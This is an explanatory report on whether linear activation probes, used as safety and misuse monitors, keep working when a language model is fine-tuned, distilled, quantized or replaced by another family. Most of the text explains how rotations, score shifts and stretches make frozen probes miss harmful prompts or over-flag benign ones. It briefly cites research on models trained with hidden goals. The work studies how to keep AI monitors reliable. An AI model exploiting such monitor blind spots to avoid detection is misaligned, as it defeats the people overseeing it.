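# Transferring Probes Between Base Models, Their Fine-Tuned Versions and Different Model Families

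## Probes, model updates and what it means for a probe to transfer

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a user is asking for help with a crime or whether a passage contains personal data. Developers fit each probe to one model, but companies then tune that model to chat, compress it to save money or replace it with a new release. Whoever runs the probe needs to know how well it transfers, meaning how far its output still means the same thing on the changed model. Much of the direct evidence comes from 2026 preprints on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of those models have no more than about 9 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for much larger commercial systems.

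### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has a typical layout, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the list, so the list at any depth is the sum of the initial list and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is the residual stream, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes as a communication channel between the layers.

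An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. People usually train probes on activations from the residual stream, where the vector's length is the model's width. Width varies between models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses models with widths of 3,584 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B), 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5,120 (Qwen2.5-14B and 32B).

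### Training a linear probe

Training a probe starts with labelled prompts. Tsatsos used XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe, so a classifier that only detects the word "kill" cannot tell them apart. The researcher runs every prompt through the model and records the activations at one layer.

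A prompt produces one activation per token, but the probe needs a single vector. One solution is to keep only the last token's activation, because attention in these models cannot draw on later positions and so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. Duan (2026) does this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, as do Wu and Wei (2026) in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* for the simpler of their two probe designs. The alternative is pooling, which averages the activations of several tokens. Tsatsos averages the last eight. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) average over the whole prompt in some experiments and over the user's message in others. The choice matters once the model changes, because a chat model normally gets its prompts inside a template with extra markers, so the last token may be a marker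 instead of the user's final word. Tsatsos avoids this by giving every model raw text.

Some coordinates of an activation are also up to twenty times as large as any other. Tim Dettmers reported this pattern, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates its cause. The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. These means and standard deviations are part of the probe, just as its weights are, because every later activation has to be scaled with the same values.

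A linear probe then scores a prompt x with a weighted sum:

s(x) = w · z(x) + b

Here z(x) is the prompt's pooled and standardised activation, w holds one weight per coordinate, and b is an offset. The dot product multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results. Most researchers find w and b by logistic regression, which looks for values that give harmful prompts high scores and benign prompts low ones, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Shire and Kim minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ loss, where the loss measures how badly each training prompt's score fits its label, so a small C shrinks the weights strongly. They fit on 3,200 prompts and use 800 others to choose C and the layer. A cruder method, which needs no optimisation, subtracts the mean activation of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe ones and scores a new prompt by projecting its activation onto the resulting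 direction.

The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score s(x) changes only when an activation moves along it. A model can therefore change a lot without affecting a probe's scores, as long as its activations move at right angles to w, but even a small shift along w can disrupt them. An update may rotate the direction that separates the two classes, shift all activations together or stretch them, and each of these affects the scores differently.

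Some probes are more complex. A last-token probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 3,584 weights, while the larger design that Wu and Wei compare it with covers every layer and token and has 100,352. Most transfer experiments use linear probes.

### Thresholds and errors

To turn a probe's scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold T and flags every prompt that scores at or above it. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts flagged, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts flagged. The two rates at the chosen T make up the probe's operating point. Shire and Kim set T to the lowest score that at most 1% of a held-out set of benign calibration prompts reach. With 1,000 such prompts, T is near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can determine its value. To average this out, they redraw the split between calibration and test prompts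 1,000 times.

Researchers more often report AUROC (some write AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC involves no threshold, it can be high even when a probe performs poorly at its operating point. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, Shire and Kim's probe had an AUROC of 0.916 on the safety dataset Aegis 2.0, yet at the threshold for 1% false positives it caught only 42% of harmful prompts. An update can also change performance at the operating point without changing AUROC. If the new model adds the same positive amount to every score, the ranking stays the same, but benign prompts that scored just below T now score above it. Researchers who claim that a probe "still works" therefore need to specify whether its ranking or its operating point was preserved.

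### Why reuse is attractive

The alternative to reusing a probe is to train a new one for every model, which takes labelled examples. Wu and Wei measured how many are needed for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Getting halfway from chance to the best result each model allowed took about 8,200 examples on the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and about 240 on the 72-billion-parameter model. New models also come out quickly, and Tsatsos notes that each of the four base models in the study had at least two successors within months. Probes are now used in live monitoring as well. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of misuse probes on its Gemini models. They also report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth of what a language-model classifier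 costs, since the monitored model computes the activations anyway. Outside auditors also have an interest in reusing probes, because they may have to examine one model after another with a limited stock of labelled prompts.

### The ways a model changes

A base model is trained only to predict text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model family, was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens and then trained on another 100 billion. Post-training comes next. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of good replies. For Olmo 3's "Think" version, these were about 2.3 million worked reasoning traces. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies in which one is better, commonly through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 200,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning rewards the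 model for its own successful outputs. The Olmo developers also made a set of models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without earlier tuning.

The order of post-training stages varies. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, whereas Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses both models, along with OLMo 3, because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage. These checkpoints let a researcher work out which stage disturbed a probe, which is impossible with only the first and last models.

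Distillation trains a model on text that a stronger model generated. DeepSeek made the R1 distilled models in Tsatsos's study by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama base models on 800,000 samples curated with R1, its reasoning model.

LoRA is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. The developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an addition of rank 16 (the length of the thin matrices' short side) has about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the nearly 17 million in the original. The developer can keep the addition as a separate adapter or merge it into the weights. Duan tested both forms, with adapters for general instructions, for safety and for the removal of private information.

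Basic quantization involves no training. It stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so the model takes less memory and costs less to run. QLoRA trains a LoRA addition on top of a quantized model.

A new release can bring several changes at once. Shire and Kim compared 18 pairs of published checkpoints, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that seven pairs differed in configuration as well as weights, for example in how the model encodes token positions or in vocabulary size. Two releases also changed the default system text that the chat template places before a conversation. If a probe misfires after such a release, a user cannot tell from the scores alone which change was responsible.

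The largest step is to a different family, such as from Llama to Qwen, where another developer has trained another model from scratch.

### Why shared ancestry matters

A successor is a model made by further training or altering another model, and it begins with its parent's weights. Shire and Kim found that, before the first training step, their LoRA-adapted models reproduced the base model's activations bit for bit at all 17 layers they examined. Each activation coordinate therefore starts with the same role in the successor as in the parent, and training then changes it. Because of this shared starting point, an operator who applies the parent's probe to the successor has some reason to expect a meaningful score.

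Further training can change a model's weights only slightly. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the attention weights of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with those of its image-capable descendants LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. The average difference, measured as a matrix norm, was about 0.03, compared with about 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B. They also trained a separate probe on every attention head (each layer has several, working in parallel) and used its accuracy to score how well that head distinguishes truthful answers from invented ones. Even when they used different datasets for different models, the scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 between Vicuna and its descendants, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and Mistral. The result shows that the same heads carry the same information within a family, but because they trained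 new probes on each model, it does not show that a probe trained on one model would work on another without retraining.

Two separately trained models have no common starting point. Their widths often differ, and a probe with 3,584 weights cannot run on a vector of 4,096 coordinates. Width can also change between versions in the same family, which is why Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3.

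A probe can fail to transfer even between models of equal width, because the models may use different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that every part of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix, so one could transform the whole stream by any invertible matrix, adjust the other matrices to compensate, and get a model that computes the same function in different coordinates. They tried this with random rotations on a 200-million-parameter model and found a negligible effect on its loss. *Convergent Learning* (2015) makes a narrower point about neural networks in general. Reordering the units within a layer, and the outgoing weights to match, produces an equivalent network. Coordinates can also differ between independent training runs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) trained the same small image network five times on handwritten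 digits and found very similar shapes in the five activation spaces but incompatible coordinates.

The argument from arbitrary coordinates is not conclusive. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates, which should not happen if all directions were equal. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it adjusts each weight separately. But favouring some coordinates does not make two models assign the same concept to the same coordinate. If a probe's direction is effectively random with respect to the other model, its cosine with the direction it needs will typically be around 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so the two directions are nearly at right angles. Tsatsos cites a consistent result from Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built models with hidden goals and found that the directions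 that exposed them carried over only between models with the same base.

### Four levels of transfer

"The probe transfers" can mean anything from reusing the probe unchanged to training a new one almost from scratch. The table orders the options by how much the operator has to supply.

| Level | What the operator changes | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing: weights, offset, scaling and threshold stay as they were | A changed model of the same width |
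| Threshold re-set | The threshold T only | Benign prompts to run through the changed model |
| Activations realigned | The input: a fitted map carries the new activations back into the old model's space | Unlabelled text run through both models |
| Refit | Everything: a new probe on the changed model | Labelled prompts |

A frozen probe is stale when its performance has dropped past a stated limit. Duan's limits, which later work has borrowed, apply to probes that start with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Such a probe is stale if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70. Both limits use AUROC, which measures ranking, so a probe can stay within them even when its false-positive rate is far from the intended rate.

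Re-setting the threshold can bring the false-positive rate back to its target, but it doesn't change the probe's scores, so the AUROC stays the same. Shire and Kim re-set it using 1,000 of the benign prompts originally used to set the threshold, so this needs no new labels.

Realignment is possible because running the same text through both models gives pairs of activations, which show how one space corresponds to the other. Duan fits one map A for each combination of model, update and layer, and feeds the mapped activation to the old probe. Restandardisation is a simpler method that only re-estimates the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the changed model. An activation map can also convert between vectors of different lengths, so it is the only option short of refitting when the new model comes from another family.

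Refitting needs no new labels if the operator has kept the old labelled prompts and the labels describe the prompts themselves, since a request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it. Labels that describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it refused, have to come from the new model. In both cases, the refit probe is the reference for the other three levels. A linear map followed by a linear probe is also a linear probe on the new activations, so realignment cannot beat the best possible refit, although it may beat a refit trained on too few labels.

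Refitting the probe also helps distinguish drift from erasure. If the refit probe succeeds where the frozen probe fails, the representation has drifted, meaning the information is still there but the old weights no longer detect it. If both probes fail, the model has probably lost the information (erasure), and no map or threshold can recover it. A failed linear refit doesn't prove erasure, though, because the model may still encode the information nonlinearly.

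## How rotation, shift and stretching of activations change a probe's scores

Suppose the same prompt goes through a model before and after an update. At the layer the probe uses, the old model produces an activation h and the new model produces h'. One way to describe what the update did is

h' = A h + c + r

The matrix A can rotate, stretch or flatten the activation space, and the vector c shifts every activation by the same amount. A and c are the same for all prompts, while the residual r, the part of the change they don't explain, varies between prompts. Any update fits this description if r is large enough, so it is only informative when A and c account for most of the change.

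### What reaches the score

The probe standardises an activation before weighting it, but one can fold that step into the weights. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation gives a vector v, and a matching change to the offset gives b₀. The formula s = v · h + b₀ then produces exactly the same scores from raw activations. On the new model, the frozen probe computes

s' = v · (A h + c + r) + b₀ = (Aᵀv) · h + v · c + v · r + b₀

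where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The term v · c is a single number, so it shifts every score equally. The term v · r adds a different amount to each prompt, which acts as noise unless it differs systematically between harmful and benign prompts. The effect of A depends on Aᵀv. If Aᵀv is v times a positive number g, the scores stretch by a factor of g and the prompts keep their order. If Aᵀv points in another direction, the frozen probe behaves like a different probe on the old model, and the order can change.

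As with the original weights w, only movement along v changes the score. If v = (1, 0), an activation at (2, 3) keeps its score if it moves to (2, −40) and gains 0.5 if it moves to (2.5, 3). In a model of width 4,096, an activation can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing a given probe's score.

Movement nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction v can still change the scores if it is large enough. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and separately on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences. They then measured how far the average benign activation had moved, in units of each coordinate's standard deviation. It moved 29 units with Alpaca and 51 with PKU-SafeRLHF, in both cases within three degrees of perpendicular to v. The cosine with v was −0.001 for Alpaca and 0.041 for PKU-SafeRLHF, so the movement along v was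 about 0.04 units for Alpaca and 2.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF. At the worst layer, the probe with its frozen threshold flagged benign prompts at 1.6 times the target rate after tuning on Alpaca and 21 times the target rate after tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF.

### When a change of coordinates explains everything

The description is exact, with r = 0, in a case that Lee and Kondor (2026) analyze in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Two models of equal width give identical scores to every possible next token on every input, and each computes those scores by multiplying its final activation by an output matrix. If the activations span the whole space and both output matrices have full rank (meaning that every direction in activation space affects the output), one model's final activations equal the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix, plus a constant vector if the output layers have offsets. They also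 prove an approximate version, in which models with similar outputs have final activations that nearly match after a linear map.

In this exact case, a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀv and offset b₀ − v · A⁻¹c gives every prompt the same score on the new model as the old probe gave on the old model. If A is a rotation, these weights are v rotated along with the activations. A frozen probe fails because it keeps the old v, even though the new activations contain the same information.

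This argument applies to any probe that can use every coordinate, but not to one restricted to a few. Lee and Kondor fitted two probes with squared and product terms to simulated data and then changed the coordinates. After they adjusted the full probe algebraically for the new coordinates, it reproduced its old outputs to within about one part in a hundred billion. The probe limited to the 50 terms that mattered in the old coordinates did far worse than a constant guess. They also prove that the only probe families with a finite number of parameters that can be adjusted for every affine change of coordinates are polynomials up to some degree, of which linear probes are the simplest useful case.

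A chat-tuned or distilled model doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise, because its developers trained it to produce different outputs. Probes also usually use middle layers, where Lee and Kondor caution that the relationship need not be exactly affine. The theorem is therefore a reason to try an affine map first, but experiments are needed to measure how good the approximation is.

Their own experiments suggest that this varies by concept. They point out that only the part of the activation that affects the probes' scores needs to match between models. For a set of probes, this part is the activation's projection onto the span of their weight vectors. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used unlabelled text to fit a linear map between the relevant parts of the two models' activations, and tested the probes on Mistral-7B. The jailbreak and sentiment probes had almost the same AUROC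 on Qwen (0.974 and 0.975), but on Mistral the jailbreak probe fell to 0.669 while the sentiment probe scored 0.972. With a randomly initialised network as the target, AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63, so the target model's training did contribute to these results.

### How much a rotation costs

Tsatsos uses signal detection theory to estimate how much a probe would lose from rotation alone. Assume that harmful and benign prompts have normally distributed scores with the same spread σ, and that their means are d'σ apart. The number d' is then the separation between the classes in units of their spread. If one picks a harmful and a benign prompt at random, the difference between their scores is also normal, with mean d'σ and spread σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

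AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the two classes form round clouds in the new model's activation space, with the same spread σ in every direction. The best linear probe points along the line between their centres. If a frozen probe is at an angle θ to that line, the distance between the centres along its direction is only cos θ times the full distance. The spread along that direction is still σ, so the separation falls from d' to d' cos θ.

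For example, if a probe refit on the new model has an AUROC of 0.90, then d' = √2 × 1.28 = 1.81. A frozen probe at 30° keeps 87% of this, or 1.57, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1.11), or about 0.87. The table applies the same calculation to other angles.

| Angle | Share of d' kept | Frozen AUROC if refit reaches 0.90 | Frozen AUROC if refit reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
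| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moderate rotations reduce a probe's performance only slightly because the cosine falls slowly at small angles. The rotations of 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured between base models and their successors would lower a probe at 0.90 by 0.01 to 0.05.

Real activation clouds are not round, so rotations by the same angle can have very different effects. Suppose the class centres are 2 units apart along the first coordinate, the spread there is 1, and the probe uses only that coordinate. Its AUROC is 0.92. If the activations rotate by 30° while the probe stays fixed, the distance between the centres along the probe shrinks to 1.73. With round clouds, the spread along the probe stays at 1 and AUROC falls to 0.89. If the second coordinate has a spread of 5, the rotation mixes some of that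 variation into the first coordinate, so the spread along the probe grows to 2.65 and AUROC falls to 0.68.

An update could also leave the first coordinate unchanged and create a new difference of 1.15 between the classes along the second. The line between the class centres again turns by 30°, but the frozen probe's scores stay the same. A refit probe could use the new difference to do better, so the frozen probe would do worse than the refit probe even though its own performance hadn't dropped. Tsatsos therefore presents cos θ as a reference point, not as a model of the data.

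### How a shift or stretch breaks a threshold

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, benign prompts that used to score at least 1.83 now reach the threshold, and the share flagged rises to 3.4%. If the update instead turns each score s into 1.2s + 0.5, benign prompts that used to score at least (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.525 reach the threshold, and the share rises to 6.4%. AUROC doesn't change in either case because both maps preserve the order of the scores.

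The next table adds harmful prompts with a mean score of 1.81 and a spread of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.90, the same as in the rotation example.

| Change to every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 30% | 0.90 |
| Add 0.5 | 3.4% | 49% | 0.90 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 2.6% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 0.5 | 6.4% | 61% | 0.90 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.2% | 15% | 0.90 |

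When scores shift upward, the probe flags more harmful prompts but also more benign ones, so an operator who looks only at detections might mistake the shift for an improvement. A downward shift is more dangerous for a safety monitor because the probe flags fewer prompts and misses more harmful ones.

Shire and Kim tested whether shifts and stretches explain how false-positive rates change in real updates. They measured the mean and standard deviation of benign scores before and after each update, applied the corresponding shift and stretch to the old scores, and counted how many crossed the threshold. In their first set of model pairs, the false-positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 combinations of pair and layer. Shift and stretch together reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 103 of these, while shift alone did so in only 32. In a second set of 22 combinations,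 shift and stretch together succeeded in 17 and shift alone in 9. The calculation uses scores from after the update, so it can explain these changes but not forecast them. The normal distribution is also only an approximation, since in eight of the nine cases they checked, the top 1% of benign scores began higher than it would predict.

Stretching all the scores is different from weakening the signal within them. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) compared a shift with a weakened signal in simulated data with 64 coordinates. A large shift left AUROC at 0.804 but cut accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. To weaken the signal, Varshney shrank the activations to 0.3 of their size along one direction that accounted for most of the variation in the probe's score. The noise in the other directions stayed the same size, so it became larger relative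 to the signal, and AUROC fell to 0.670.

A shift in scores and a weakened signal need different repairs. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weakened signal. To tell the two apart, Varshney recommends plotting the new scores against the old ones for the same prompts and fitting a line, which requires no labels. After a pure shift, the line has a slope of 1 and fits perfectly. After the severe weakening, the slope was 0.45 and the line explained only 72% of the variation. Varshney created these changes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often either occurs.

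### Why similarity measures can mislead

Measuring how similar the two models are would be more convenient than running these tests. The most common measure is the cosine between the direction that separates the classes in one model and the corresponding direction in the other.

A few very large coordinates can dominate the cosine. Suppose two directions both have the value 100 in one coordinate and independent random values of +1 or −1 in the other 4,095. Their cosine is about 10,000/14,095, or 0.71, although the other coordinates are unrelated. Tsatsos found that, for the same pair of models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version), cosines computed from raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave a stable value of 0.82.

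Even then, the angle depends on which directions one compares. For the same pair, the weight vectors of the frozen and refit probes had a cosine of 0.67, or an angle of 48°, while the directions joining the class means were 35° apart. Tsatsos notes that two regularised probes can have different weights even when the underlying directions agree, so 0.67 is a lower bound on how well those directions agree.

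Varshney raises a separate problem, which is that both directions are estimates from a limited number of prompts. Suppose a researcher has n prompts per class, splits them in half and computes the difference between the class means in each half. Let the true distance between the means be δ, the spread in each coordinate σ and the number of coordinates d. Sampling noise adds about 4dσ²/n to the squared length of each estimate but contributes nothing on average to their dot product, because the halves are independent. The expected cosine between the two estimates is therefore about

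1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nδ²/(dσ²)

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose activations have 1,536 coordinates, the expected cosine between two estimates of the same direction was 0.994 with 256 prompts per class and 0.982 with 89. A cosine of 0.982 corresponds to an angle of 11°, even though the activations have not rotated.

Varshney applies this to a cosine of 0.996 that Chhabra and Khalili reported in 2025 between the refusal directions of a full-precision and a quantized model. They did not report n, so a reader can't tell whether 0.996 is strong evidence that the direction survived. Estimates from the same prompts share much of their sampling noise, which raises the cosine, so a high value can partly result from reusing the prompts. In Varshney's own test with 89 prompts per class, simulated 4-bit quantization gave a cosine of 0.965. Split halves within the 4-bit model gave a cosine of 0.980,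 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and Varshney concludes that the direction rotated. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999 and the test detected no movement. The test covers one small model, and it can't detect a drop in cosine of less than about 0.01.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the larger rotations that Tsatsos measured after distillation, because a split-half correction changed their cosines by at most 0.03. But the earlier examples show that the angle alone, even if measured exactly, doesn't determine how well a probe will perform.

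Other measures compare the whole activation space. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) puts the activations for the same prompts into two matrices, X and Y, with one row per prompt, and subtracts each column's mean. It then computes

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 when the two sets of activations have the same shape up to a rotation and a uniform change of scale.

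CKA is therefore a poor guide to whether a frozen probe will still work. It subtracts the means, so it misses any constant shift, which can break the probe's threshold. Rotating the whole space by 90° leaves CKA at 1 even if the frozen probe drops to chance. CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a model has one direction with a variance of 100 and another, which the probe uses, with a variance of 1. If an update deletes the second direction, CKA is still 0.99995. Conversely, CKA can fall because of changes in directions that the probe ignores. Shire and Kim found that CKA between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 at every layer they examined, yet the frozen probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled.

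### Separating drift from erasure

An update has caused drift if A is invertible and r is small. It has caused erasure if A shrinks the direction that separates the classes to zero or nearly zero, or if r is large enough to hide that separation.

There is not always a sharp line between the two. In the earlier example, the class centres are 2 units apart, the spread is 1 and the AUROC is 0.92. If an update shrinks that coordinate to a tenth of its size, the spread shrinks too, and a refit probe with a weight ten times as large does as well as before. But if the update also adds noise with a spread of 1, the centres are 0.2 apart and the total spread is about 1. The best AUROC from that coordinate is then 0.56, so for practical purposes the information is gone.

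Refitting a probe on the new model distinguishes drift from a loss of linearly available information, if the refit probe uses the same layer and held-out prompts as the frozen one. Suppose AUROC was 0.95 on the old model and the frozen probe gets 0.80 on the new one. A refit probe that reaches 0.94 has recovered 14 of the 15 lost points, which indicates drift. A score of only 0.82 suggests that most of the information is no longer linearly available at that layer. Duan ran this test in 42 cases, and the refit probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, according to Shire and Kim's summary.

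The comparison should include the threshold as well as AUROC. In Shire and Kim's experiments, many frozen thresholds produced too many false alarms, but refitting changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002. The ranking had barely worsened, so only the threshold needed resetting.

A refit probe can fail even if the information has not been erased, since the information may have moved to another layer or become nonlinear. In an extreme example of nonlinear encoding, Lee and Kondor hid two binary variables in 64 coordinates and tested whether probes could tell if the variables were equal. A linear probe got 50% balanced accuracy, which is chance, while a probe with squared and product terms got 100%.

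A refit probe can also score well by learning a different cue that happens to predict the labels. Tsatsos found that a classifier using only short character sequences from the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. A similar score from a refit probe on that dataset would be weak evidence that the model had kept any representation of harmfulness beyond the wording.

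## What fine-tuning keeps and changes inside a model

A probe tests only one concept at one layer, so researchers have also compared models before and after fine-tuning with other tools, most of which need no concept labels. The results mostly indicate that fine-tuning reuses what the base model already computes. There is less evidence that the reused parts respond to the same text as before, which a frozen probe also depends on.

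### Reading predictions from the middle layers

A model's output matrix normally turns the final activation into next-token scores. Applying it to a middle layer's activation often gives nonsense, partly because the model represents information differently at different depths. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) corrected for this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* by training a translator for each layer, a matrix plus an offset that converts the layer's activation into a form the output matrix can use. Each translator is trained to match the model's own final prediction, so training needs no labeled data. Together, a translator and the output matrix act much like tens of thousands of linear probes, each estimating how likely one token is to come next.

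The researchers trained translators on LLaMA-13B and copied them unchanged to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, using Vicuna's own output matrix. They compared this copied lens with one trained on Vicuna itself. On RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training text, the copied lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final predictions. On a set of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

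The translators stayed fixed, so this test is closer to applying a frozen probe than to refitting one. It suggests that most next-token information stayed in the same coordinates. But the test covers only one pair of models from 2023, and because it averages over whole datasets, a change limited to a few kinds of prompt would barely affect the result.

### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Another approach is to find which parts of a network perform a task and check whether the same parts perform it after fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues did this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small models whose abilities they controlled. They first trained a transformer to count letters in a string, and nearly all the counting examples were about the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, on strings that usually or always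 had one more b than a. The model could get these strings right by counting a and adding one.

The fine-tuned model seems to have learned that shortcut. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a and damaged the new ability. A linear probe trained on the fine-tuned model could still recover the count of a. The paper calls the small added transformation a wrapper around the old ability.

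They found something similar in models that write short stories. They fine-tuned these models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again and compared them with a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Two of the fine-tuned models and the comparison model all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the two fine-tuned models reached 56% and 44%, while the comparison model reached 31%, which suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability without removing it.

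How much of the old information survived fine-tuning depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a hundredth of the pretraining rate, probes recovered the information about as well as before. At a tenth, their accuracy fell when the model had rarely practised the new task during pretraining. These probes were refit after fine-tuning, so a frozen probe might still have failed.

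*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied larger models on a task called entity tracking. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then has to name the contents of one. To find the circuit responsible in Llama-7B, the researchers ran each puzzle alongside a scrambled version. They copied activations from the scrambled run into the normal one, along one path between components at a time, and looked for the paths where this most reduced the probability of the right answer. This led them to 72 attention heads. They then tested those heads in three fine-tuned models by replacing the output of each head outside this set with its average.

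| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None (base model) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random guessing would score 0.14, and random sets of heads scored about zero. The 72 heads therefore still account for most of the performance after fine-tuning, and in the arithmetic models they outperform the whole base model. But when the researchers searched those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. Fine-tuning had strengthened the original circuit and added more heads to it.

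Even if the models use the same heads, those heads may write their results in different directions. The researchers tested this more directly by copying activations of the circuit's components from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, with no map in between. Llama-7B got better at the task, which would be unlikely if the models had stopped sharing coordinates, though the experiment covers only one task.

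### Sparse autoencoders and feature drift

Models appear to represent many more concepts than an activation has coordinates, so a single coordinate rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. An encoder determines which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder adds up their directions. Researchers train the network only to reconstruct activations accurately, then interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

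If fine-tuning left the activation space largely intact, a dictionary trained on the base model should also work on the chat model. A 2024 experiment tested this on Mistral-7B by replacing the chat model's activations at a middle layer with a dictionary's reconstructions and measuring the next-token loss. On a scale where 100% matches the original activations and 0% matches setting them to zero, the base model's dictionary scored 98.85% and the chat model's own scored 99.01%. Scores on this scale tend to be high because setting the activations to zero raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. The two scores correspond to losses of about 1.80 and 1.79, so the dictionaries were almost equally good.

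The test left out activations with unusually large norms, which neither dictionary could reconstruct when they came from the other model. These made up about 0.2% of Mistral's activations and occurred mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. They could still matter for a probe that reads only the last token of a chat template, because that token may always be a line break. Training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million originally, fixed the problem. The dictionaries did not transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, probably because the two versions' weights differ by an unusually large amount.

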